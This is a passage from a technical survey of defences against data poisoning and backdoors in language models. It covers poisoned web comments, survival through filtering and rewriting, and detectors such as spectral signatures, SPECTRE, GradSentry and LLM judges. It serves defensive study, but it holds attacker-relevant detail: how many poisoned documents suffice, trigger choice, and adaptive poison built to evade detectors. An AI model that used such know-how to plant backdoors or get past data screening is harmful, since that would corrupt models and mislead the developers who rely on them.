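The estimate could be too high or too low. Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful postings. But in a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, and an attacker limited to those pages would need about 820,000 random attempts. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page does not show. The researchers did not test this because they did not want to harm real sites.

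A larger doubt is whether 250 comments would be enough. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37 words would have the same effect. When Graf and colleagues trained models on poisoned comments, the smallest amount they gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. That many would take more than seven million random attempts.

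Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The comparison assumes the most an attacker could do, which is to post a poisoned comment on every page that has a comment section. In Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, that is some 73 million pages.

The cleaning steps discard nearly all pages, poisoned or not. The filters kept 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary comments and 5.5 per cent of pages with poisoned comments. As a poison detector, they would have a recall of 94.5 per cent and a false positive rate of 92.8 per cent, which is little better than discarding pages at random. This is expected, because the filters score whole pages and a short comment hardly changes the score. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival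 did not improve significantly.

Cleaning therefore protects a corpus mainly by making it smaller. That helps against an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents, but an attacker can compensate by posting more. Adding a filter for low-quality pages would make little difference.

Knowing how text gets into the corpus can be more useful than inspecting the text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no advertiser's text in any of them, because browsers load the advertisements after the page. Developers who use these archives don't need to scan such advertisements for poison. They could also keep out poison posted in comments by removing all comments before extracting the text. This would work whatever the poison looked like, but it would also remove genuine discussions.

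A less drastic option is a kind of incremental scan that compares each page with the copy from an earlier crawl and flags any new text from users. This would concentrate the checking on the parts that strangers can change. However, many pages in the August archive that Paris and colleagues announced have no earlier copy.

### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose, as well as filtering them. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects poisoned pages. They took between 257 and 310 poisoned pages of each type that had passed the filters, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

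Rewriting destroyed nearly all the poison that depended on exact strings. The combination of a trigger and gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of pages, a rate that would reduce 250 such pages to three. Text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 per cent. In pages meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent but the harmful content survived in 70 per cent, so a model trained on the rewritten pages would still learn from harmful answers, mostly without the trigger.

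Ordinary claims survived rewriting much more often. Statements that one company's products were better than another's remained in 65.3 per cent of pages, since a faithful paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning. The prose in Hu and colleagues' experiment also contains a claim, that a certain file path calls for a certain command. Rewriting might preserve it, provided the attacker's web address also stayed intact, but neither study tested this. Even where rewriting removes the poison, it remains in the training data if the developer also trains on the original text.

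### Opposite results on model size

The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoned documents that scans miss, and the two studies that looked at model size found opposite trends.

Graf and colleagues trained five models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data that included trigger-free questions and answers favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the largest model did so in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6, leaving about 14 per cent of the effect. In the smallest model, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4,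 leaving about 40 per cent.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models retained more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger and 0.1 per cent poison, the success rate after all later training was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. These rates count 32 tries together, which exaggerates how often the backdoor works. That does not explain the trend, because the success rate per try also rose with model size, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent.

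The results most likely differ because the poisoned behaviours differ. Clean fine-tuning data probably never contained Hu and colleagues' triggers, so training on it would have done little to remove the responses they set off. Training on ordinary conversations is more likely to weaken a preference that shows up in any conversation. The format of the poison may also matter, since Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which resemble the chat transcripts that worked badly for Hu and colleagues.

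The amounts of data also differed. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest read about twenty times as much poison as the smallest. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens and the same poison. Their results also varied between runs, with the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time, so it would be unwise to skip a scan in the belief that a larger model will forget the poison or that later training will remove it.

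### The chance of finding one poisoned document

Scanning a whole corpus with a capable model takes a lot of computing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another language model, estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over its entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers wanted to select factual text, but searching for poison with a classifier of that size would take about as long. Scanning a random 1 per cent of the corpus would take around 2,000 GPU-hours.

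Such a sample can be surprisingly good at revealing that an attack has taken place. Suppose the corpus contains k poisoned documents, the developer scans a random share s of it, and the scan has recall r. Each poisoned document has a chance s of being in the sample and, if it is there, a chance r of setting off the scan. The chance that the scan catches any particular one is therefore sr, and the chance that it misses that document is 1 − sr. The chance of missing all k of them is (1 − sr)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

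1 − (1 − sr)^k.

With 250 poisoned documents, a 1 per cent sample and a recall of 50 per cent, this is 1 − 0.995^250, or about 71 per cent. Other combinations give the following chances:

| Share scanned | Recall | 250 poisoned documents | 2,500 poisoned documents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |
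| 5% | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

For a given number of poisoned documents, the chance of catching at least one depends only on the product of s, the share of the corpus scanned, and r, the detector's recall. A developer can therefore make up for a weak detector by scanning more text. Scanning 10 per cent of the corpus with 10 per cent recall gives the same chance as scanning 2 per cent with 50 per cent recall. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 250 documents with 50 per cent recall, the developer would need to scan about 2.4 per cent of the corpus.

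The formula assumes that the detector catches or misses each document independently, which is often untrue because one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. If a detector catches every rare-string trigger but no file-path triggers, and attackers use the two equally often, its average recall is 50 per cent. Scanning a 1 per cent sample would then reveal a 250-document attack only about 46 per cent of the time (92 per cent of rare-string attacks and no file-path attacks). Two different detectors with modest recall may be more useful than one that scores well on a single type of poison.

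The sample also has to consist of randomly chosen pages. If a developer instead scans a few complete websites and the attacker has poisoned only one site, the scan will probably miss all the poison.

### Removing enough of them

Finding one poisoned document in a sample is enough to warn of an attack, but scanning a sample can't make the corpus safe, because that requires removing nearly all the poison, including any outside the sample. Even a full scan may not remove enough. If an attacker has planted 2,500 documents and the scan has 90 per cent recall, 250 remain, which was enough to implant the gibberish backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested.

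If a scan has recall r, an attacker who wants 250 documents to remain must plant 250 ÷ (1 − r). That is 2,500 documents at 90 per cent recall, 25,000 at 99 per cent and 250,000 at 99.9 per cent. A scan with 60 per cent recall would defeat an attacker who had planted only the minimum of 250, because it would leave 100, the number that failed. The attacker can respond by planting more, and the effort this takes depends on the route. Under Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments, a scan with 90 per cent recall would raise the number of random attempts from 190,000 to 1.9 million.

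False positives make it hard to investigate what a scan has flagged. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a scan has 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The scan would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one flag in 4,400 would be real. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A reviewer who read a random thousand of them would have a 20 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 4.4 million.

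The 71 per cent chance calculated above is therefore the chance that a poisoned document is somewhere among the flagged pages, where someone still has to recognise it. A 1 per cent sample of Common Crawl's August archive contains 21.4 million pages, so a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would add about 21,400 clean pages to the one or two poisoned ones.

Deleting the flagged documents is much easier than reading them. A million documents are 0.1 per cent of a billion, and a developer who already discards most of the web would lose little by deleting them, unless the false positives were concentrated in something valuable, such as writing about computer security. Developers who filter for other reasons accept far greater losses. *DETER* (2026) used medical text as a test case and removed 99 per cent of medical documents by discarding 20 per cent of the corpus. More than half of the discarded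 documents were not medical. A threshold that better balanced false positives and missed documents would have left 15 per cent of the medical documents in place.

Filtering in stages can reduce the computing needed for a full scan. The AliceAI developers used filters that needed less computing to narrow down the text before it reached their large classifier, which cut the computing by more than a factor of ten while keeping about 95 per cent of the documents they wanted. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of a corpus, tested sending documents to a classifier only if they contained at least two words from a list. This produced fewer false positives than deleting all those documents, but more misses. A later stage cannot catch poison that an earlier one has let past, so if the first stage finds 95 per cent of it, an attacker with 5,000 documents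 still gets at least 250 through.

These filters were also easier to build than a filter for poison, because their developers knew what medical or biological text looks like and could train and test a classifier on examples of it. A developer looking for poison usually has no examples of the attack until somebody finds one.

Removal may become much easier once somebody finds one poisoned document. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents, but the command always pointed to the same web address. A developer who had found one of them could search the whole corpus for that address, which takes little computation and produces almost no false positives. The best use of a sample may therefore be to find that first document. This kind of search wouldn't work for a false claim about a company or a medicine, because each page can word the claim differently.

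## Statistical detectors: from spectral signatures to gradient entropy

Statistical detectors can help a developer who has not yet found a poisoned document and so has no web address or phrase to search for. They look for a group of examples that a model processes differently from the rest, whatever the poison looks like. Researchers built the early detectors for small image classifiers. GradSentry (2026) applies the idea to data for fine-tuning language models.

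### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. In one attack, they altered a single pixel in pictures of aeroplanes, labelled the pictures as birds and added them to the training set. The network learned to classify almost any picture with that pixel altered in the same way as a bird.

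The pictures vary so much that a comparison of their raw pixels does not separate the poisoned ones. The trained network makes the difference larger. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and in the later layers these numbers reflect whatever the network uses to choose a label. For a clean picture that might be a wing or a beak, and for a poisoned one it is mainly the altered pixel. The detector searches for this difference as follows:

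1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and collect their representations from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most (the top singular vector, v).
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, which is ((r − r̄)·v)² for an example with representation r and an average of r̄.
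6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the developer thinks there could be.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

Suppose ten pictures are labeled "bird" and the network represents each with only two numbers. The average of the ten representations below is (3, 3).

| Picture | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
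|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean | (0, 2) | (−3, −1) | 8 |
| Clean | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) | 8 |
| Clean | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Clean | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (6, 8) | (3, 5) | 32 |
| Poisoned | (8, 6) | (5, 3) | 32 |

On a graph, these points vary most along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The squared projection of a point (x, y) on that diagonal is (x + y)²/2, so the first poisoned picture scores (3 + 5)²/2 = 32. A developer who expects at most two poisoned pictures would remove three, both poisoned ones and one of the clean ones that score 8.

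In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. With 500, the detector left no more than seven in the training data. With 250, it usually left ten or fewer, but in one case it left 57. After retraining, the attack success rate fell to within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data.

The mathematics suggests why rarer poison is harder to find. Let D be the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε the share of examples that carry poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups reliably if

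D² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

When 10 per cent of the examples are poisoned, D has to be about 7.7 times σ, rising to 24 times at 1 per cent and 77 times at 0.1 per cent. The detector can work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy example D² is 50 and the condition requires 60, yet both poisoned pictures still score highest. But a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, enough for the gibberish backdoor, would be extremely hard to find this way.

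### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also trained a network on the suspect data and compared examples with the same label. They compressed each example's representation to ten numbers and divided the examples into two clusters, instead of scoring them along one direction.

The clustering step always produces two clusters, even when all the data is clean, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. The new network gives most clean examples the label they already had, but it gives most poisoned ones the label of the class they came from because it never learned the trigger. Comparing the sizes of the clusters is another test, and it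 needs less compute. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at most, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15.

In one test, Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, until about 10 per cent of the negative class was poisoned. The clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. It also made the attack easy for a person to recognise, because the signature was among the most characteristic words of the smaller cluster, along with "good" and "fun". However, all these tests used fairly large amounts of poison, at least 10 per cent of a class.

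*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed a weakness of spectral signatures that a small change to the toy example shows. Suppose the clean pictures at (1, 3) and (3, 1) were instead at (−5, 9) and (9, −5). The average would stay the same, but the points would now vary most along the other diagonal, where the two unusual clean pictures score 98 each and the poisoned ones only 2. The detector would throw out the unusual clean pictures and probably keep the poison.

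SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of the clean data with methods that limit the influence of outliers, then rescales the representations so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. In the altered example, perfect estimates would put the poisoned pictures at a squared distance of about 33 from the clean average, and no clean picture above 4. SPECTRE also combines several directions in its score, in case the poison does not lie along a single one.

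In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, the attack made a network classify trucks as deer whenever a certain pixel was present. This table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining:

| Poisoned pictures | No filtering | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

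With 125 poisoned pictures, the two older methods made the attack stronger because they removed clean pictures and left the poison. With 250, spectral signatures did much worse than in most of the original paper's results. The two experiments used different classes and pixels, so a detector's recall can vary greatly with details a developer could not know in advance.

### GradSentry's score

The early detectors compare examples with the same label, but the answers in a language model's fine-tuning set rarely fall into a few labelled classes. These detectors also need a model already trained on the suspect data. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduced GraCeFul, which avoids both problems by using gradients. An example's gradient is a set of numbers describing how training on it would change each of the model's weights.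 GraCeFul converts the gradients to frequencies and clusters them. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients but scores each example separately.

GradSentry computes the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into a score for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. This gradient is a large matrix, so GradSentry saves time by keeping only the first eighth of its rows and columns.

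Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. GradSentry finds the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divides each by their total to get its share:

pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).

It then calculates the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the strength is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If eight are equally strong and the other eight have none, H is log 8 / log 16, or 0.75.

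Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned examples have higher entropy than those of clean ones. They suggest that a clean example mostly reinforces a few patterns the model has already learned, whereas a poisoned one also trains it to connect a trigger with a response, which spreads the gradient over more patterns.

To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of entropy scores across the whole dataset. If the curve has one peak at low entropy and another at high entropy, the threshold is the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, as in a very small or entirely clean dataset, the threshold is 0.7. In either case, the developer doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

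### GradSentry's results

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and four question-and-answer datasets with between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples each. The triggers were rare strings (such as "cf"), a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the input, and text rewritten in the style of the Bible. In the standard tests, 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

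GradSentry had a recall of 100 per cent in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data never gave the planted response in the tests. The false positive rates below follow from the figures that Zhao and colleagues report for the rare strings and for datasets without poison:

| Dataset | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | False positive rate | False positive rate with no poison |
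|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 340 of 340 | 271 of 3,061 | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 500 of 500 | 2 of 4,500 | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 500 of 500 | 4 of 4,500 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 500 of 500 | 25 of 4,500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

On WebQA, nearly half of the flagged examples were clean. GraCeFul did better there, flagging 301 of the 340 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The 39 it missed were too few to plant the backdoor. But when WebQA contained no poison, GraCeFul discarded almost half of it. This failure matters more to a developer who checks every delivery, because most deliveries are probably clean.

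Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples from 1 to 90 per cent, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100 per cent. At 1 per cent, WebQA would contain only about 34 poisoned examples, and if the false positive rate stayed near 9 per cent, GradSentry would also flag about 300 clean ones. GradSentry remained accurate when most of the data was poisoned, while GraCeFul and another clustering method did badly.

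The results depend on which part of the model supplies the gradient. When the researchers used one of the middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged almost every example. The scores still separated poisoned from clean examples quite well, and a better threshold would have found about 95 per cent of the poisoned ones with few false alarms. But a developer would need known poisoned examples to find that threshold.

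A more serious limitation of the tests is that every attack planted the same response, an invitation to click on a malicious link at the end of the answer. The recall of 100 per cent was therefore measured on four kinds of trigger but only one kind of harm.

The added text may explain the result better than the trigger does. The gradient is a sum with one term for each word or piece of a word, so a long answer can spread it over more patterns than a short one. Clean answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, and the link made the poisoned answers longer. If length drives the score, GradSentry could miss poison that replaces one short answer with another, and it would tend to flag clean examples with long answers. Comparing poisoned and clean answers of equal length would show whether length is the cause.

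Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. The attacker surrounded the trigger with ordinary sentences and included more of the correct answer, but kept the malicious link. Recall remained at 100 per cent. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead design the poison to have low entropy, which they consider difficult and did not test. They also note that computing separate gradients can take a lot of memory, and that nobody has shown that the method works for pretraining.

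### Poison that does not stand apart

All these detectors require access to the model's internal values, so they don't work with a model available only through an online service. Most also rely on a limit on the amount of poison. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need an estimate of the maximum number of poisoned examples, and activation clustering usually treats the smaller cluster as suspect. GradSentry needs no such limit, but all the detectors depend on separability, meaning that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones.

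Poisoned examples are not guaranteed to differ statistically from clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor by adding hats to pictures of cats. The labels were correct and the pictures were plausible, but the resulting model tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat. They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its ordinary photographs of tennis balls lead a model to answer "tennis ball" whenever one appears, even if the picture mainly shows something else. A detector has no general way to distinguish planted patterns like the hat from natural ones like the tennis ball, so it must rely on assumptions about how attackers behave or what clean data looks like.

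Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which an extra example changes the model's predictions most. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it without poisoning anything. Measuring feature strength directly takes a lot of computation. To illustrate it on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their detector uses an approximation that requires less.

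Separability held for many of the attacks known in 2022, but Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, showed that an attacker can design poison that largely lacks it. Their poisoned examples teach the model a weaker link between trigger and label, and vary more among themselves. The same two lead researchers then compared several detectors in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). This table gives the recall for an ordinary patch and for two attacks designed to avoid separation:

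| Data | Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adapted patch | 1.1% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adapted blend | 51.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary patch | 98.0% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Adapted patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
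| Traffic signs | Adapted blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

SPECTRE found most of the adapted poison in CIFAR-10 but none among the traffic signs, so it is risky to generalise from one dataset. The traffic-sign figures for spectral signatures overstate how well that detector worked, because it also flagged between 18 and 38 per cent of the clean pictures in those tests.

Confusion training, in the last column, is Qi and colleagues' response to this problem. It forces the model to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, which normal training may not do. The developer takes a small set of pictures known to be clean, gives them random wrong labels and mixes them into the training data with a heavy weight. These labels prevent the model from learning the ordinary classes from features such as wings or wheels, but it can still learn to link the trigger to its label because the trigger never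 appears in the clean set. The examples that the model still classifies according to their labels are therefore probably poisoned.

In the tests above, this method flagged less than 4 per cent of the clean images. It takes several extra rounds of training, and for CIFAR-10 the developer needed between 250 and 2,000 clean images. Qi and colleagues tested it on images and on software files that may contain malware, so its value for language models is still unknown.

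Poisoned examples without a trigger may have no single feature that makes them stand out. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job and left the task description unchanged. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate the poisoned examples in the three models tested. A tool that scans the code itself for known security flaws also missed some of them and raised false alarms. Researchers have continued to adapt spectral signatures to code with triggers, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

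Ordinary text can also carry poison without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert a chosen name, animal, year or place into poems while behaving normally on other tasks. With the most effective version of the attack for each model, ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were enough to make 11 of 12 models insert the chosen item more than 70 per cent of the time. To make the examples look natural, one language model wrote them and another chose the smoothest version. GradSentry's tests included no poison like this, so its recall for it is unknown. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an even subtler kind of poison that survived 11 data-level defences.

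### The cost of scanning again

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all need a model trained on the suspect data, and the developer must then train again on the examples that remain. Each scan therefore adds roughly one training run. Qi and colleagues point out that a developer can clean the data with a small model and then train a larger one on the cleaned data, which reduces the extra compute. Even so, these methods are better suited to scanning a small fine-tuning set before a training run than to daily checks.

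They are also poorly suited to small deliveries of data, because they need more examples to find the right direction reliably as the share of poison falls and as the representations get longer.

GradSentry can run much more often because it uses the model as it was before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues measured 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, scanning a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples would take 33 to 83 minutes, so a developer could scan every delivery. A billion examples would take about 5,600 to 13,900 hours on the same hardware, and typical web pages are much longer than these questions and answers.

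Incremental scanning is also straightforward because an example's score does not depend on the rest of the dataset. The developer can keep the old scores, compute new ones for each delivery and recalculate the threshold. For a small delivery, recalculating the threshold is safer than using the default of 0.7. The best threshold for WebQA was about 0.82, and the default would have flagged many more of its clean examples. Clean scores differ so much between datasets that a separate threshold for each source would probably be best.

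The stored scores become outdated when the developer changes the model. On one dataset, the best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so the developer would have to score everything again after switching to a new base model. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, old scores would be of little use by the next cycle. GradSentry tests only fine-tuning on written answers, whereas Cursor trains on rewards derived from users' reactions.

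## Screening bought-in and crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Statistical detectors measure how a model responds to an example and ignore its content. Developers who buy fine-tuning data or collect it from the public can also scan the text itself with rules, anomaly detectors or a language model that judges each example. These content scans also suit developers who fine-tune a model through another company's online service. The scans can find text that is plainly out of place, but in two recent tests they missed most of the poisoned examples because those examples looked like ordinary training data.

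### Rules and word lists

The simplest content scan checks the data against a list of things that should not appear in it, such as long runs of random characters, invisible text, markers from chat transcripts, or web addresses that the developer has not approved. These rules need very little compute, and a reviewer can see why a rule flagged something. They catch close to 100 per cent of the strings on the list but miss everything else.

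Some triggers contain no string that a developer could put on a list to search for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that a researcher trained to repair vulnerable code. On code from most projects, they only made the repair. On code from the Linux kernel, which they identified by its file paths and coding style, they also added a harmless line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. A developer could search for the added line instead, but would have to know what it was, and a real attacker would choose one that looked like ordinary code.

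Random strings may also make poor triggers. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained web agents, AI systems that operate websites for a user. With 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, attacks succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time when the trigger was readable text and 8.4 per cent when it was random identifiers of the same length. Hu and colleagues likewise found in pretraining that a file path worked better than a rare string. The random trigger in the web tests was 100 tokens long, and a short string like "cf" might be easier to learn. Even so, a list of suspicious strings may mostly catch attacks that would have worked badly anyway.

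Rules can be more useful when they check what the model learns to do. In the main experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, every poisoned example included a step that sent the user's information to the attacker's server. A developer who listed the outside addresses in the data and investigated the unfamiliar ones would probably have found the attack without knowing the trigger. But the researchers point out that an attacker could choose a different action, such as deleting data or changing someone's permissions, which would leave no unfamiliar address.

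### How a language model judges an example

A language model can assess qualities that a list can't capture, such as whether an answer fits its question. The developer writes an instruction describing what to reject. The model reads the instruction with one example and returns a verdict or a score.

If the judge gives each example a score, say from 0 to 10, the developer can set a threshold by testing the judge on planted examples. People then read the flagged examples and decide which to remove. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

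*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) includes the instruction given to a judge that screened data for a model that solves mathematical and coding problems. Furukawa and Oprea told the judge to keep an example only if it served that purpose, responded to the request, and contained no harmful content, private information or attempt to get round safeguards. They also told the judge to treat the whole example as untrusted and ignore any instructions inside it. This matters because an attacker could write an example that orders the judge to approve it.

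The wording of the instruction limits what the judge can find. Under this one, a wrong solution was not automatically a reason for removal if it was a reasonable attempt. That makes sense for crowdsourced data, which contains many honest mistakes, but it would also let through poisoned examples with plausible wrong answers. To catch those, the judge would have to solve every problem itself, which takes a more capable model and more compute.

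### The cost of judging a million examples

The cost depends on the length of the examples, the model's price and the number of examples that people have to check. The following calculation uses invented prices and lengths. It assumes 800 tokens for each example, 700 for the instruction and 20 for the verdict. It also assumes that the judge flags 4.6 per cent of the examples, about the same share as in Furukawa and Oprea's test, and that a reviewer reads one example a minute.

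| Work for a million examples | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model reads examples and instruction | 1.5 billion tokens | $0.50 per million | $750 |
| Model writes verdicts | 20 million tokens | $2 per million | $40 |
| People read flagged examples | 767 hours | $40 per hour | $30,700 |

On these assumptions, human review accounts for over 97 per cent of the cost, so a judge with fewer false positives would be worth several times the price. Asking the judge to write 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add only $1,000. But if each example were a 20,000-token record of an agent's work, the judge's reading alone would cost over $10,000.

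Deleting the flagged examples unread would save the reviewers' time, but bought-in data is more expensive to lose than web pages. If a contractor charged $5 an example, deleting 46,000 examples would waste $230,000.

The developer bears most of this cost only once per delivery. A verdict depends only on the example, the instruction and the judge, so, unlike GradSentry's scores, it remains valid when the developer changes the base model. A new rule needs so little compute that the developer can run it over every old delivery the day it is written.

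### A hundred poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones

Furukawa and Oprea tested their judge and three anomaly detectors on poisoned examples that contain nothing harmful. The attacker wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed to the fine-tuning data. These questions may be private or valuable. In each poisoned example, the instruction asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the response is a question on that topic. A model trained on these examples tends to answer similar requests by repeating questions from its training data.

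The researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model. The share of other people's questions that they could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4 to 8.4 per cent. Fifty poisoned examples worked about as well. In a test with a smaller model, 100 poisoned examples were about as effective among 10,000 clean ones as among 2,500, so buying more data would not have weakened the attack.

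A text anomaly detector learns what most texts in a dataset are like and gives a high score to any that differ. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and measures how far each text is from them. DATE trains a model on tasks such as spotting replaced words, on the assumption that it will do worse on unusual text. SIK converts each text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, into a form in which isolated texts are easier to find.

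Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts and set each anomaly detector to flag 2 per cent of the rest. This matched the proportion of poison in the mixture, which a real developer would not know. In the table, the first figure is recall and the figure in brackets is precision, the share of flagged texts that were poisoned.

| Detector | Instruction only | Response only | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
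| CVDD | 0% (0%) | 38.8% (36.9%) | 14.3% (13.6%) |
| DATE | 40.0% (2.0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SIK | 0% (0%) | 2.0% (2.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% (1.7%) |

Five of the nine anomaly-detection settings found no poison. SIK's best recall was 2 per cent, no better than a developer could expect from flagging 2 per cent of the texts at random. The judge also did no better than chance, flagging a slightly higher share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. Its percentages work out to about 235 flagged examples, four of them poisoned.

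The judge's failure is surprising because its instruction should have covered this attack. The instruction was to consider what each example asked for, not just whether it contained mathematical words or questions. Asking for a new question is different from asking for a solution, but the judge evidently let nearly all these requests through.

DATE's 40 per cent recall overstates its performance. The percentages are consistent with only five different poisoned instructions remaining after the researchers removed duplicates, and DATE flagging two of them along with about 100 clean ones. If so, the attacker had used each instruction about 20 times, and a developer who counted repeated instructions before removing duplicates might have noticed the attack, although the attacker could then have varied the wording.

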